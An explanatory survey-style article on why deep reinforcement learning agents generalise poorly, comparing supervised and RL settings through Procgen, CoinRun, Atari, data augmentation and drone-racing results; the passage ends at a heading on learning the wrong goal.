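# Generalisation and robustness in deep reinforcement learning: inherited from machine learning or specific to it?

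## Generalisation and robustness in supervised and in reinforcement learning

Deep reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a neural network learns to make decisions by trial and reward. Engineers have used it to build programs that play video and board games at or above human level, to control robots and to shape the answers of language models. Generalisation is a trained system's ability to do well in situations that were not in its training. Robustness is its ability to keep performing when something disturbs its inputs or surroundings.

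Agents trained by deep reinforcement learning often generalise poorly and lack robustness. An agent that has mastered ten levels of a video game may fail badly on the eleventh, as Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues observed in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018). *Zero-Shot Context Generalization in Reinforcement Learning from Few Training Contexts* (2025) still listed poor performance outside the training conditions as a basic weakness of the method. But image classifiers trained without reinforcement learning also make mistakes on unfamiliar data. Some of the agents' trouble may therefore come from the neural network and the limited data, and some from what reinforcement learning adds. Researchers disagree about how much comes from each, and about how well remedies for other neural networks work for agents.

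### Supervised learning

Supervised learning trains a model on a fixed set of inputs paired with correct outputs. For example, the inputs could be pictures of mazes seen from above, each labelled with the first move of the shortest route to the goal. The network receives a picture x and outputs a prediction f(x), and a loss function L measures how far this prediction is from the correct label y.

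Bertoin and Rachelson (2022), in *Local Feature Swapping for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, set out the standard definitions. The pairs (x, y) come from some probability distribution p, and the designer wants a low average loss over the whole of it. That average is the risk:

$$\mathcal{R}(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim p}\,[L(f(x),y)]$$

Nobody can compute the risk directly because p is unknown, so training minimises the empirical risk, which is the average loss on the n training examples. The generalisation gap is the risk minus the empirical risk. To estimate this gap, researchers measure the test error, which is the model's average loss on a test set of examples not used in training.

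All of this assumes that training and test examples are independent draws from the same distribution ("i.i.d."). Even then, a large network can overfit, memorising its training mazes and labelling every one correctly but doing much worse on new ones. Regularisation changes a learning algorithm with the aim of lowering the test error without spoiling the training error. Examples are a penalty on large weights, dropout (switching off random units during training) and data augmentation (training on altered copies of the inputs). If the training mazes come from a generator but the test mazes are drawn by hand, the assumption fails, and a low test error on generated mazes is little evidence of a low error on hand-drawn ones.

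### The maze as a reinforcement learning problem

In reinforcement learning, an agent in one cell of the maze has to find the goal without labels. The *state* s is the layout together with the agent's position, and an *action* a is a move in one of four directions. A transition function T gives the probability of each next state. The *reward* is 1 on reaching the goal and 0 at every other step. States, actions, transitions and rewards together make up a Markov decision process (MDP). "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on earlier history. An episode is one attempt at the maze.

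A *policy* π(a|s) is the rule that turns a state into an action or into probabilities over actions. Here the policy is a neural network. Training looks for the policy with the highest expected *return*, the sum of rewards in an episode with later rewards discounted by a factor γ:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t} \gamma^{t} r_t\Big]$$

With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 at step 20 counts for about 0.82, and the same reward at step 60 for about 0.55. Discounting therefore favours the shorter route even when the agent is rewarded only at the goal.

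A *value function* predicts the return to be expected from a state, V(s), or from a state and an action, Q(s, a). Many algorithms learn it by comparing predictions at successive steps. After a move from s_t to s_{t+1} with reward r, the algorithm makes the update

$$V(s_t) \leftarrow V(s_t) + \alpha\,[\,r + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)\,]$$

where α is a small step size. The target, r + γV(s_{t+1}), contains a prediction by the very function in training. This is bootstrapping, and nothing in the labelled maze pictures corresponds to it: there the correct move stays correct whatever the network currently outputs.

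An agent that sees the whole maze from above observes the full state, but agents often see less. Cobbe and colleagues' RandomMazes environment generates square mazes with sides of 3 to 25 cells, and the agent sees only the 9 × 9 patch around itself. Such a problem is a partially observable MDP (POMDP), and a good policy for it needs memory because the agent must recall where it has already been.

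### Levels and the generalisation gap

So far there is only one maze. Generalisation becomes a problem once there are many, and Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describe the whole collection with a single object, the contextual MDP:

$$\mathcal{M} = (S', A, O, R, T, C, \phi, p(s'|c), p(c))$$

S′, A and O are the underlying states, actions and observations, while R and T are the reward and transition functions. The new element is C, the set of contexts. Each context c specifies one *level*, which in the maze game is one layout. In practice, c may be the random seed from which a generator builds the walls, or a list of physical settings such as friction and gravity. The function φ determines what the agent observes in a given state and context, p(s′|c) is the distribution of starting states, and p(c) is the distribution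 of levels. Unlike ordinary state, a context cannot change within an episode, so the maze walls stay fixed throughout.

Write J_c(π) for the expected return of policy π on level c. Kirk and colleagues average this over the training levels, average it again over the test levels, and define the generalisation gap as the difference:

$$\text{gap}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{c\sim\text{train}}\,[J_c(\pi)] \;-\; \mathbb{E}_{c\sim\text{test}}\,[J_c(\pi)]$$

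The order is the reverse of the supervised one because return is maximised and loss is minimised. The usual test is zero-shot, meaning the agent gets no further training on the test levels, although a policy with memory may still adapt within an episode. In Procgen, the suite of generated games from *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (2019), a standard protocol trains the agent for 25 million steps on 200 levels and then tests it on the full range of levels.

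The generalisation gap can be small even when an agent performs badly. Suppose an agent earns an average return of 0.9 on its training mazes and 0.6 on new ones, a gap of 0.3. An agent that moves at random might earn 0.1 on both, a gap of zero. Kirk and colleagues therefore recommend judging a method by its test return first and using the gap as a supplement.

The difficulty of the test depends on where its levels come from. If the same generator produces both the training and test mazes, the situation resembles the i.i.d. assumption of supervised learning. If the agent trains on mazes of up to 15 cells a side and is tested on mazes of 25, the test levels come from a different distribution. The size of this difference can vary. Kirk and colleagues give the example of an agent that trains with friction between 0.5 and 1 while gravity stays at 1, and with gravity between 0.5 and 1 while friction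 stays at 1. A test with both at 0.5 combines familiar values in a new way. A test with friction at 1.1 and gravity at 1.5 uses values outside the training ranges, and Kirk and colleagues see no reason to expect a standard policy to cope with it. *Zero-Shot Context Generalization in Reinforcement Learning from Few Training Contexts* states more generally that generalising from a few contexts is impossible without some prior structure.

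Robustness is a different demand again. Here something perturbs the agent's situation, by chance or on purpose: noise in the picture, a floor that has become slippery, an opponent who plays to win. Bertoin and Rachelson express the difference through what the designer maximises. For a spread of possible environments, each with its own transitions T and rewards R, the objective is an average; for a robust MDP it is the worst case:

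$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{T,R}\,[J(\pi)] \qquad\text{against}\qquad \max_\pi \; \min_{T,R}\, J(\pi)$$

A policy that solves 95 of 100 mazes and walks into a pit in the other five performs well on average but very badly in the worst case. So evidence that a training method narrows the generalisation gap is not enough to show that it makes agents robust.

### Testing agents where they trained

For years, most experiments in deep reinforcement learning could not have shown a generalisation gap, because they used the same levels for training and testing. The standard benchmark was the Arcade Learning Environment, a collection of Atari 2600 games, and researchers reported an agent's score on the same game they had trained it on. Cobbe and colleagues suggest that this is also why regularisation was so rare in the field, because a method for closing the gap brings no visible benefit when no gap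 is measured.

*Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (2017) used a deliberately crude program, the Brute, to demonstrate a further weakness of the Atari games. Almost all the games are deterministic, meaning that they start in the same state and the same sequence of actions always leads to the same result. The Brute exploits this by keeping a tree of every sequence of play it has tried and following the best one so far, with occasional random departures. In an earlier evaluation, it beat the best learning method of the time on 45 of 55 games. In Asterix, it scored 6,909, against 3,501 for DQN, the deep Q-network, which learns Q-values from the pixels on the screen. The experimenters then introduced "sticky actions", where the game repeats the previous action in place of the new one with probability 0.25 at each step. The Brute's score fell to 308, while DQN's fell only to 3,123.

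With sticky actions, DQN lost little on any of the five games in the comparison, so it was not replaying a memorised sequence of moves. But sticky actions do not change the layout, the colours or the enemies, so an agent that responds sensibly to the screen may still depend on details of that one game.

Witty, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, checked for this with Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man in which the player earns points by traversing the lines of a grid. They wrote their own version of the game so they could edit its state, and started a trained agent with a single line segment already filled in. Although this left the agent slightly closer to finishing the level, its reward dropped about tenfold. *HackAtari* (2024) applied the same idea to many of the original games by overwriting their memory while they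 ran, and reported that moving the walls in Ms. Pac-Man lowered agents' scores, a sign that the agents had learned a route rather than how to navigate.

A lower score on an altered game might only mean that the altered game is harder. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, tried to rule this out by choosing alterations that should not make the games harder. In one version of Freeway, a game about crossing a busy road, all the cars stand still. Roughly 130 people each practised one of 15 games for 10 to 15 minutes, then played both the original and an altered version. People scored higher on the altered version in 13 of the games. The agents, after 200 million frames of training, mostly scored lower on the altered versions, and even IMPALA, the most robust of the pixel-based agents, lost more than half its score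 on 10 of the 15 games.

However, IMPALA performed so well initially that its average over a wider set of altered games was still above that of expert humans. The rearranged Ms. Pac-Man maze is also weaker evidence than the other games, because human players did notably worse on it too, though their performance fell less than that of any agent.

Benchmarks adopted separate training and test levels gradually. One built on *Sonic the Hedgehog* divided the game's existing levels into two sets, but there were too few training levels for agents to learn much that transferred. Generating levels removed the shortage, first in the GVG-AI games and in CoinRun, a platform game by Cobbe and colleagues, and later in Procgen. These benchmarks made it possible to measure the failure to generalise, but they do not by themselves identify its cause, since a classifier might fail just as badly if someone changed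 the colours of its images.

### When the policy chooses the data

To find a cause peculiar to reinforcement learning, one has to know where it departs from supervised learning. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2019), in *On the Generalization Gap in Reparameterizable Reinforcement Learning*, start by lining the two up. An episode corresponds to a training example, and the return of the episode corresponds to the loss on the example. Side by side, the two objectives look almost the same:

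$$\min_f \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal{D}}\,[\ell(f,x,y)] \qquad\qquad \max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{s\sim \mathcal{D}_\pi}\,[R(s)]$$

In supervised learning, the distribution 𝓓 is fixed, and changing the predictor f changes the loss on each example. In reinforcement learning, the reward function R is fixed, and changing the policy π changes the distribution 𝓓_π from which the episodes come. For example, a network that mislabels a picture of a maze is trained on the same picture again in the next pass through the data, whereas an agent that starts turning left at the first junction stops collecting experience of everything to the right.

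This complicates the idea of a held-out test set. Witty and colleagues point out that testing an agent on a held-out part of its recorded experience would measure only how well it uses data it already has. An agent that had explored only one corner of the maze could pass. They sort states by whether and how the agent could reach them. *On-policy* states are those the agent meets by following its own policy, such as the cells along its usual route. *Off-policy* states are ones the agent could reach but its policy avoids. *Unreachable* states obey the rules of the game, but no sequence of moves in the training environment leads to them, as with the Amidar board with one line already filled. The traditional Atari score measures performance on the first group only. Witty and colleagues call this repetition and rank it as the weakest form of generalisation.

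Wang and colleagues also split the generalisation gap in two. The *intrinsic* error comes from having seen only a finite number of episodes of an unchanging environment, and they liken it to overfitting. The *external* error comes from a change in the environment between training and test, which is closer to what other fields call transfer. (They go on to bound both errors mathematically for environments that are smooth enough.)

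It is less clear how to classify a new level of the same game. Wang and colleagues class the CoinRun experiments as mostly external error, because the set of levels changes. Kirk and colleagues count such levels as draws from one distribution. Bertoin and Rachelson treat all the levels of a game as parts of a single MDP, of which training has explored only some regions. The measurements are the same on every reading, but the supervised problem that seems to be the right comparison changes. For levels from a common generator, Kirk and colleagues' reading is the most useful because it shows how small the sample is. Training in Procgen uses 25 million steps but only 200 levels.

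### Does reinforcement learning add difficulties of its own?

Kirk and colleagues sorted the methods that researchers had proposed up to 2021 for improving generalisation. Some make training more like the test, for instance by randomising the appearance of the environment. Others prepare the network for the remaining differences, through regularisation or built-in assumptions about what matters. Kirk and colleagues write that the reasons for using either kind mostly apply equally to supervised learning, but that reinforcement learning has further problems, including data that shift during training and the need to explore, which deserve more study than they had received. The number of methods borrowed from supervised learning is only limited evidence that the problems are inherited too, because researchers borrow what already exists.

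Ghosh (2021), in *Why generalization in RL is difficult*, argues that generalisation is harder in reinforcement learning than in supervised learning, even in theory, because an agent trained on a limited set of levels must act while uncertain which environment it is in.

Korkmaz (2024), in *A Survey Analyzing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, attributes poor generalisation to two causes. The first is incomplete exploration: in any large problem the agent visits only a fraction of the states, which biases what it learns about the rest. The second is a set of problems intrinsic to deep neural networks, such as their sensitivity to tiny, deliberately chosen changes in the input. The second cause originates outside reinforcement learning. The first is harder to place, because every finite dataset leaves something out, but an agent is unusual in that its own policy determines what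 is left out.

These positions are compatible with one another, and none of them says which cause is at work in a given failure. For that it helps to have three categories:

- An *inherited* difficulty appears equally when the same kind of network learns from fixed data by supervised learning.
- A *shared* difficulty appears in any learner with a certain feature, such as changing data or decisions in sequence, whether or not it uses reinforcement learning.
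- An *RL-specific* difficulty disappears when one removes an ingredient that only reinforcement learning has.

To test whether a failure is inherited from machine learning or specific to reinforcement learning, researchers can remove one ingredient of reinforcement learning while keeping the network and the data the same, and see whether the failure remains.

| Ingredient | How an experiment can take it out |
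|---|---|
| The agent gathers its own data | Train it on a recording of another agent's play |
| The data change as the agent learns | Train a fresh network on data from the finished policy |
| The value targets contain the network's own predictions | Use the returns measured in complete episodes |
| Decisions come in sequence | Score each decision separately against a correct answer |

In the maze game, an experimenter could record the positions that an agent met in its 200 training mazes, label each with the correct move, and train an identical network on those labels. If the supervised network chooses wrong moves in new mazes as often as the agent does, the difficulty is inherited. If it does much better, some ingredient of the reinforcement learning caused the difficulty, and the experimenter needs another experiment to identify it. The experimenter must then check whether that ingredient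 also occurs outside reinforcement learning. For example, a network that learns to drive by copying a human makes decisions in sequence without ever receiving a reward, so a failure that comes from the sequence alone is not specific to reinforcement learning.

The comparison also works in the other direction, by adding only repeated decisions to a classification task. Ghosh turns an ordinary set of labelled images into a game in which the agent keeps guessing the label of one image until it is right, with a penalty for every wrong guess.

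In practice, it is difficult to remove one suspected cause of a failure without changing anything else. Switching from bootstrapped targets to measured returns changes the values that the network learns, which changes the policy and therefore the data, so an experimenter who wants to isolate the effect of bootstrapping also has to hold the data fixed. Removing a suspected cause also often reduces a failure without eliminating it, which indicates that the failure has at least two causes.

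### The origin of a remedy

Knowing where a difficulty comes from is not enough to tell what will cure it, but a difficulty inherited from supervised learning sometimes responds to the same remedy in both settings. One example is reliance on irrelevant visual detail. Bertoin and Rachelson designed a layer that randomly swaps neighbouring positions in the network's internal map of the image during training, so that the network cannot rely too heavily on exactly where something appears. They first tested it without reinforcement learning, on networks that learned handwritten digits from one collection and then had to read digits from another. The plain network got 81.6 per cent right on the second collection and the network with the new layer 91.2 per cent, while two common regularisers, dropout and batch normalisation, lowered accuracy. The same layer then improved agents' results on unseen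 Procgen levels.

Data augmentation was harder to carry over to reinforcement learning, although it addresses the same inherited difficulty and is routine in image classification. Kirk and colleagues describe work by Hansen and colleagues, who argued that altering images indiscriminately makes the Q-value targets more variable and learning less stable. Hansen and colleagues therefore applied the alterations only to certain parts of the calculation. Both the difficulty and the remedy came from supervised learning, but the remedy had to be reworked because of bootstrapping.

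Igl and colleagues found that the shifting data in reinforcement learning leave a network with features that generalise badly, even when its performance on the training levels does not suffer. They addressed this with distillation, a form of supervised learning. At intervals, they trained a freshly initialised network to copy the current policy's outputs, so that the new network learned from data that shifted much less.

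## Overfitting to a small number of training environments

Kirk and colleagues treat an agent's set of training levels as its sample, which is usually small. But levels may not be the right thing to count. Even on a few hundred levels, an agent sees a huge number of different screens, and if every screen counted as a training example, it would have plenty of data.

Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues (2018), in *A Study on Overfitting in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, asked whether seeing so many different screens protects agents from overfitting. They built a grid maze in which the agent collects objects with positive rewards and avoids objects with negative ones, and can earn at most 2.1 points per episode. They trained separate agents on 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 mazes. In the simplest version of the game, the best agents earned the full 2.1 points on their training mazes in every case. On new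 mazes they earned −0.1, 1.2, 2.0 and 2.1 points respectively, so the training scores did not show which agents had overfitted.

They then adapted a test from supervised learning, in which researchers had given images random labels and found that large networks could still learn them. In the maze version, each object's reward changed sign with probability one half and then stayed fixed for that maze. The signs follow no rule, so an agent can do well only by memorising them. With 1,000 random mazes, agents still earned 2.0 of the 2.1 points. With 10,000 they earned 1.2, or 1.6 with a bigger network. They scored about −0.1 on new mazes, where memorised rewards could not help. So agents can memorise a limited set of levels even when those levels supply a large number of screens.

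As in image recognition, the choice of network affected how well agents generalised. Convolutional networks apply the same small filters across the whole picture, which suits a game where an object is worth the same wherever it is. After training on 1,000 ordinary mazes, convolutional networks earned 2.0 points on new mazes and fully connected networks earned 1.6, although both had perfect training scores.

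Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues also tried the sticky actions that had exposed the Brute, along with random starting positions. Training with them raised test scores slightly, but agents could still fit the random mazes almost perfectly. Adding them during testing did not reveal overfitting, because agents that did badly on new mazes still scored highly on their training mazes. A policy that has memorised a maze can recover from a few wrong moves in it, so only testing on new levels reveals the overfitting.

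### How many levels close the gap

CoinRun made it possible to measure on a larger scale how many training levels agents need. The agent must avoid obstacles as it runs from the left end of a generated level to a coin at the right end, and only the coin gives a reward. Cobbe and colleagues trained agents on sets of 100 to 16,000 levels and on an unlimited supply. Every agent trained for 256 million steps, so a larger set gave it more variety but no more experience. They compared a small three-layer network with a deeper one taken from the IMPALA agent. The scores are percentages of levels solved.

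| Training levels | Small network, training levels | Small network, new levels | Deeper network, training levels | Deeper network, new levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5 | 66.8 | 99.4 | 66.6 |
| 500 | 97.9 | 70.5 | 99.2 | 80.3 |
| 4,000 | 90.2 | 78.4 | 97.7 | 95.9 |
| 16,000 | 89.2 | 87.6 | 98.0 | 97.8 |
| Unlimited | 90.9 | 90.0 | 98.1 | 98.3 |

As the number of training levels grows, the gap shrinks towards zero, as it does with more examples in supervised learning. But the number of levels needed varies by game. In RandomMazes, the game with the 9 × 9 view, agents trained on 1,000 mazes scored 92 on those mazes and 68 on new ones. With 16,000 mazes the scores were 99 and 87, and the gap closed only at about 128,000. Cobbe and colleagues suggest that generalisation is harder in this game because it requires memory. More levels help only with features that vary between them. In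 CoinRun, for example, the coin is always at the far right, and agents go wrong when someone moves it.

Procgen extended the measurement to 16 games, including CoinRun. On the benchmark's hard setting, agents trained for 200 million steps on sets of 100 to 100,000 levels. They overfitted strongly to small sets in almost every game, and needed as many as 10,000 levels to close the generalisation gap. *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* nevertheless recommends using only 500 training levels to test generalisation on this setting, because larger experiments need too much computation to run regularly and generalisation begins to take effect at about this size. A standard Procgen result therefore measures how well a method generalises when training levels are scarce.

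In another experiment, agents always played the levels in the same order and moved on only after completing each one, much as in an Atari game. They became competent at the first several levels, but shuffling the order showed that they had learned almost nothing about the game in general.

In supervised learning, a classifier's training score usually falls as its training set grows, because there is more to fit. In many Procgen games, the agent's training score eventually rises as levels are added. In CoinRun-Platforms, a harder variant of CoinRun with several coins, the training score fell from 14.0 with 100 levels to 10.4 with 1,600, then climbed to 16.0 with unlimited levels. Cobbe and colleagues attribute the rise to an implicit curriculum, in which skills learned on easy levels help with hard ones. Exploration is part of the explanation. For eight Procgen games, the benchmark's designers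 picked out a single hard level on which random play almost never finds a reward, and an agent trained on that level alone still scored zero after 200 million steps. An agent may therefore need a variety of levels to get any feedback at all, whereas a classifier gets a label with every picture, even in a small training set.

In *A Dissection of Overfitting and Generalization in Continuous Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Ballas and Pineau (2018) found that much smaller numbers are enough in simple control tasks. About ten different starting states were enough for Acrobot, in which the agent swings up a jointed pendulum, and five for a simulated arm that throws a ball into a box. When there were five boxes and the agent had to hit the right one, even 100 starting states left a gap between training and test performance.

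They also came close to a direct comparison with supervised learning. An agent started at the centre of a covered picture of a handwritten digit, moved around to uncover parts of it, and guessed the digit. Even with 10,000 training pictures, a gap between training and test performance remained, and it was larger than when the agent received the whole picture to classify. They attribute this to the many partly covered versions that each picture now produces. The same pictures can therefore lead to more overfitting in a sequential task, but reinforcement learning may not be the cause. The agent also had less of each picture to go on, and a supervised network trained on partly covered digits might overfit as much.

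### Remedies that carried over

If overfitting to levels is inherited from machine learning, the standard remedies should help. Cobbe and colleagues tested several on 500 CoinRun levels. Weight decay, which penalises large weights, noticeably narrowed the gap between training and test scores. Dropout narrowed it less, and agents trained with it learned more slowly, needing 512 million steps instead of 256 million. Test scores also rose with data augmentation, which pasted randomly coloured rectangles over the screen, and with batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside the network using averages over each batch of data. Combining weight decay, augmentation and batch normalisation gave only slightly better results than any one of them, which suggests that they address much the same problem.

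Larger networks helped too. With 500 training levels, the deeper network scored almost ten percentage points higher on new levels, though with 100 it brought no gain (see the table above). In Procgen, doubling and quadrupling the width of that network improved both learning speed and generalisation, while the small network almost completely failed to train. Larger networks generalised better in these games, as is common in supervised learning, even though they might be expected to memorise more.

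Random behaviour during training improved generalisation in CoinRun more than weight decay, dropout, augmentation or batch normalisation. Cobbe and colleagues either replaced some of the agent's chosen actions with random ones or increased the bonus that PPO (proximal policy optimisation, the training algorithm in these experiments) gives for keeping the policy random. In the maze experiments, by contrast, added randomness did little. The different games may explain this, as may the different kinds of randomness, since repeating the last action is a milder disturbance than taking an arbitrary one. Cobbe and colleagues expected the benefit to vary considerably between environments.

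Dropout seems to have carried over least well. *Generalization in Reinforcement Learning with Selective Noise Injection and Information Bottleneck* (2019) tested dropout and batch normalisation on CoinRun agents that already had weight decay and augmentation. The paper conjectures that methods relying on random noise can make training updates unstable, and that this may outweigh their benefit when other regularisers are already in use. *Consistent Dropout for Policy Gradient Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out that dropout has worked well in networks that learn to act from fixed recordings. This is weak evidence, since it is not a controlled comparison, that the problem comes from the reinforcement learning update rather than the task of choosing actions.

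Regularisation is a poor substitute for variety when there is only one training environment. Farebrother, Machado and Bowling (2018), in *Generalization and Regularization in DQN*, trained DQN on the default mode of Atari games for 50 million frames, with or without a combination of dropout and weight decay. They then tested it on alternative modes that the games' designers had built in. For comparison, they trained agents from scratch on each test mode.

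| Test mode | No regularisation | Dropout and weight decay | Trained on the test mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway, cars change speed | 15.8 | 20.6 | 29.9 |
| Freeway, more and faster vehicles | 0.2 | 5.8 | 4.8 |
| Space Invaders, moving shields | 259 | 456 | 754 |
| Breakout, hidden bricks | 43 | 31 | 68 |

Regularisation helped in most modes but hurt in Breakout, and in most cases the agent still fell well short of one trained on the test mode. The second Freeway mode is an exception because agents trained on it from scratch rarely found the reward. Farebrother and colleagues also observed overfitting during training in Freeway, where the unregularised agent's scores on two of the other modes rose and then fell as it continued to train on the default mode. In supervised learning, the same pattern is used to decide when to stop training.

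The benefit was greater when the agent could train further on the new mode. In one mode of Hero, a cave-exploration game, an agent first trained with regularisation scored about 4,100 after 50 million frames of further training, against about 500 for one first trained without it. The results varied widely between runs, but suggest that regularisation preserved features useful for learning the new mode, even where it did little to improve play before the further training.

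### Why data augmentation needs a different form

To make an image classifier ignore colour, researchers train it on recoloured copies of its images with the same labels. Recolouring a picture of a cat does not change its correct label, and the loss depends only on the network's current output and the label.

Some alterations fail in a game because they change the correct move. A mirrored cat is still a cat, but if the screen is mirrored, "left" becomes wrong where it used to be correct. In *Automatic Data Augmentation for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Raileanu, Goldstein and colleagues (2020) identified a further problem that arises from the way PPO updates the policy, even when an alteration leaves the correct move unchanged.

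PPO first lets the current policy, π_old, play for a while and records what happens. It then adjusts the network over several rounds using the same recording. During these rounds the new policy π_θ drifts away from the one that gathered the data, so PPO corrects for the difference by maximising

$$J_{\text{PG}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_{\text{old}}}\left[\frac{\pi_\theta(a|s)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a|s)}\,\hat{A}(s,a)\right]$$

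Here Â(s, a) is the *advantage*, an estimate of how much better action a was than the policy's average action in state s. The fraction compares the probability of the action now with its probability when the agent took it. At the start of the update, the two policies are the same, so the fraction is 1.

The simple way to add augmentation is to replace the screen s with an altered copy f(s) during the update. The objective becomes

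$$J_{\text{PG}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_{\text{old}}}\left[\frac{\pi_\theta(a|f(s))}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a|s)}\,\hat{A}(s,a)\right]$$

The top of the fraction is now computed from the recoloured screen and the bottom from the original. Suppose the agent went left with probability 0.5 and this turned out well. If the network gives "left" a probability of only 0.1 on the recoloured screen, the fraction is 0.2 before any learning, and the good move gets a fifth of its proper weight. If the probabilities are the other way round, the fraction is 5. PPO stops rewarding an increase in an action's probability once the fraction passes a limit, typically 1.2, so it would learn nothing from the good move. The correction now measures how much the new colours alter the network's output as well as how far the policy has changed, and nothing limits how large the error from the colours can be.

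Raileanu and colleagues solve this by separating the two jobs. In their method, data-regularised actor-critic (DrAC), PPO's own objective uses only the original screens. The altered screens appear in two additional losses, one for the policy and one for the value function:

$$G_\pi = \text{KL}\big[\pi_\theta(a|s)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(a|f(s))\big] \qquad\qquad G_V = \big(V(s) - V(f(s))\big)^2$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL, measures how far apart two probability distributions are, and is zero when they are identical. Training maximises

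$$J_{\text{DrAC}} = J_{\text{PPO}} - \alpha_r\,(G_\pi + G_V)$$

where α_r sets the strength of the penalty. In effect, the network's answer on the original screen becomes the label for the altered one. The lesson that colour does not matter is taught by supervised learning, and PPO's fraction keeps its meaning.

On the easy setting of Procgen, with PPO's average return on new levels set to 100, simple augmentation reached 131 and DrAC 138. On the training levels they reached 109 and 120. Both methods used the best type of alteration for each game. Most of the gain on new levels therefore came from augmentation itself, and DrAC's additional seven points are smaller than the reported spread of about ten. The case for DrAC rests more on particular games in which simple augmentation kept PPO from learning a good policy. The type of alteration mattered more than the form of the loss, since DrAC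 with randomly chosen alterations reached only 103. An automatic selector that kept choosing the alterations that had recently led to high returns reached 140.

DrAC is still used, for example in *Adaptive Data Exploitation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025). Hansen and colleagues changed augmentation to deal with unstable Q-value targets, whereas DrAC protects the action probabilities. Both fixes are needed because reinforcement learning calculates its training signal from the network's own outputs, so altering the input also alters the signal.

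### What a reported gap measures

Most of these comparisons lack a reference point for very poor play. An early exception, *Illuminating Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning through Procedural Level Generation* (2018), reported that agents trained on a single level of a game modelled on *Zelda* came close to the maximum score on that level but often did worse than random play on others.

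*What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?* (Keshari, 2026) argues that every generalisation gap needs such a reference. Keshari trained PPO agents on 200 levels from each of eight Procgen games, mostly for 8 million steps, and tested them on 100 held-out levels. A policy that chose actions at random played the same levels under the same conditions.

The study also compared two ways of choosing actions in the test. PPO's policy gives a probability for each of 15 actions. The tester can draw an action according to these probabilities, as happens in training, or always take the most probable one. In Miner, a game about digging for diamonds, the results on held-out levels were:

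| Policy in Miner | Average return |
|---|---|
| Trained agent, actions drawn from its probabilities | 5.93 |
| Trained agent, always the most probable action | 0.60 |
| Random play | 1.17 |

In Miner, the same network on the same levels scores five times as much as random play if it samples its actions, but only about half as much as random play if it always takes the most probable one. Many papers do not mention which method they use. In FruitBot, however, taking the most probable action did better. A likely explanation for Miner is that an agent with only a slight preference for one action can repeat a useless move indefinitely if it must take that action every time, whereas some randomness eventually breaks the loop. Keshari considered another explanation, that several of the 15 actions do the same thing and split the probability of a good move between them. Adding up the probabilities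 of equivalent actions did not restore the score, which favours the first explanation but does not prove it.

The gap between training and held-out returns also needs to be interpreted against the returns of random play. In CoinRun, the agents trained for 8 million steps had a gap of 0.02, with returns of about 5.7 on both sets of levels. Random play earned about 3 and a perfect agent would earn 10, so the gap was small mainly because the agents had learned little. In Heist, a game of keys and locked doors, the agents earned 6.94 on training levels after 25 million steps, well above the 3.54 of random play. On held-out levels they earned 3.00, statistically indistinguishable from the 3.15 of random play. Two network designs had significantly different gaps in this game, but neither clearly beat chance on new levels, so the difference is weak evidence of which design generalises better.

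This does not overturn the earlier results. Keshari examined the published code of twelve Procgen projects. Eleven of them tested agents on held-out levels, and all eleven sampled actions from the policy's probabilities when testing agents like PPO, nine without explicitly choosing to. They used the same method on training and held-out levels, so the gaps they measured between the two are at least consistent. The main objection also does not apply to the level-count experiments, because their agents scored highly on new levels once they had enough training levels.

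Small differences between methods are more doubtful. DrAC's score of 138, for instance, is a percentage of PPO's return rather than of its margin over random play. This percentage is hard to interpret in a game like Heist, where PPO may be close to random on new levels. The original Procgen scores are easier to interpret because zero is the return of a policy trained without seeing the screen.

Keshari's agents were weak, which limits the result. Their average held-out score at 8 million steps was 0.19, on a scale where 1 is roughly the best achievable. The choice between sampling actions and taking the most probable one matters most when a policy does not yet strongly favour one action. But in Heist, taking the most probable action still did far worse than random play after 25 million steps.

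### Varied training in drone racing

Recent work on drone racing tests how much varied training environments help an agent outside video games. Reinforcement learning has produced drones that beat human champions on a fixed track, but these drones usually crash on a new one. Green, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Performance and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning for Agile Flight*, showed how narrow this skill is by adding a gate to a familiar track, directly on the path that the drone already flew. The drone passed through the new gate and then crashed.

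They trained their own policy on many generated tracks in parallel, replacing a track when the policy stopped improving on it. In simulation, it completed 69.8 per cent of unseen tracks, and a version that steered mainly from camera images completed 60.8 per cent. A 2025 method that also varied its training tracks completed 2.4 per cent, and policies trained on a single track completed none. Their policy also flew a real drone around four tracks designed by people without crashing. In simulation, it was about 15 per cent slower on those four tracks than policies trained specifically for each one.

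The poor result of the 2025 method shows that varying the tracks is not enough. Green and colleagues scored policies by dividing the success rate by the lap time, and their best policy scored 0.165. Their generator draws a smooth closed curve and places gates along it, which guarantees a flyable path. When they placed gates at random instead, the score fell to 0.081. The method of replacing tracks mattered less. Timing replacements by the agent's progress raised the score by about 10 per cent over keeping the same tracks, while replacing tracks at random lowered it by 3 per cent.

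Those comparisons of track replacement used no weight decay, and their best score was about 0.11. With a well-chosen weight penalty, the best score rose to 0.165, so one of the oldest remedies in supervised learning appears to have contributed more than the specialised schedule. However, a penalty ten times as strong harmed performance or made training unstable.

The policy comes much closer to closing the gap than its predecessors, but it still fails on three in ten unseen tracks. Its success also depends on a simulator that can produce many suitable tracks quickly. Green and colleagues have not yet shown how it handles moving gates, new obstacles or kinds of track that their generator does not produce.

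## Relying on accidental features and learning the wrong goal

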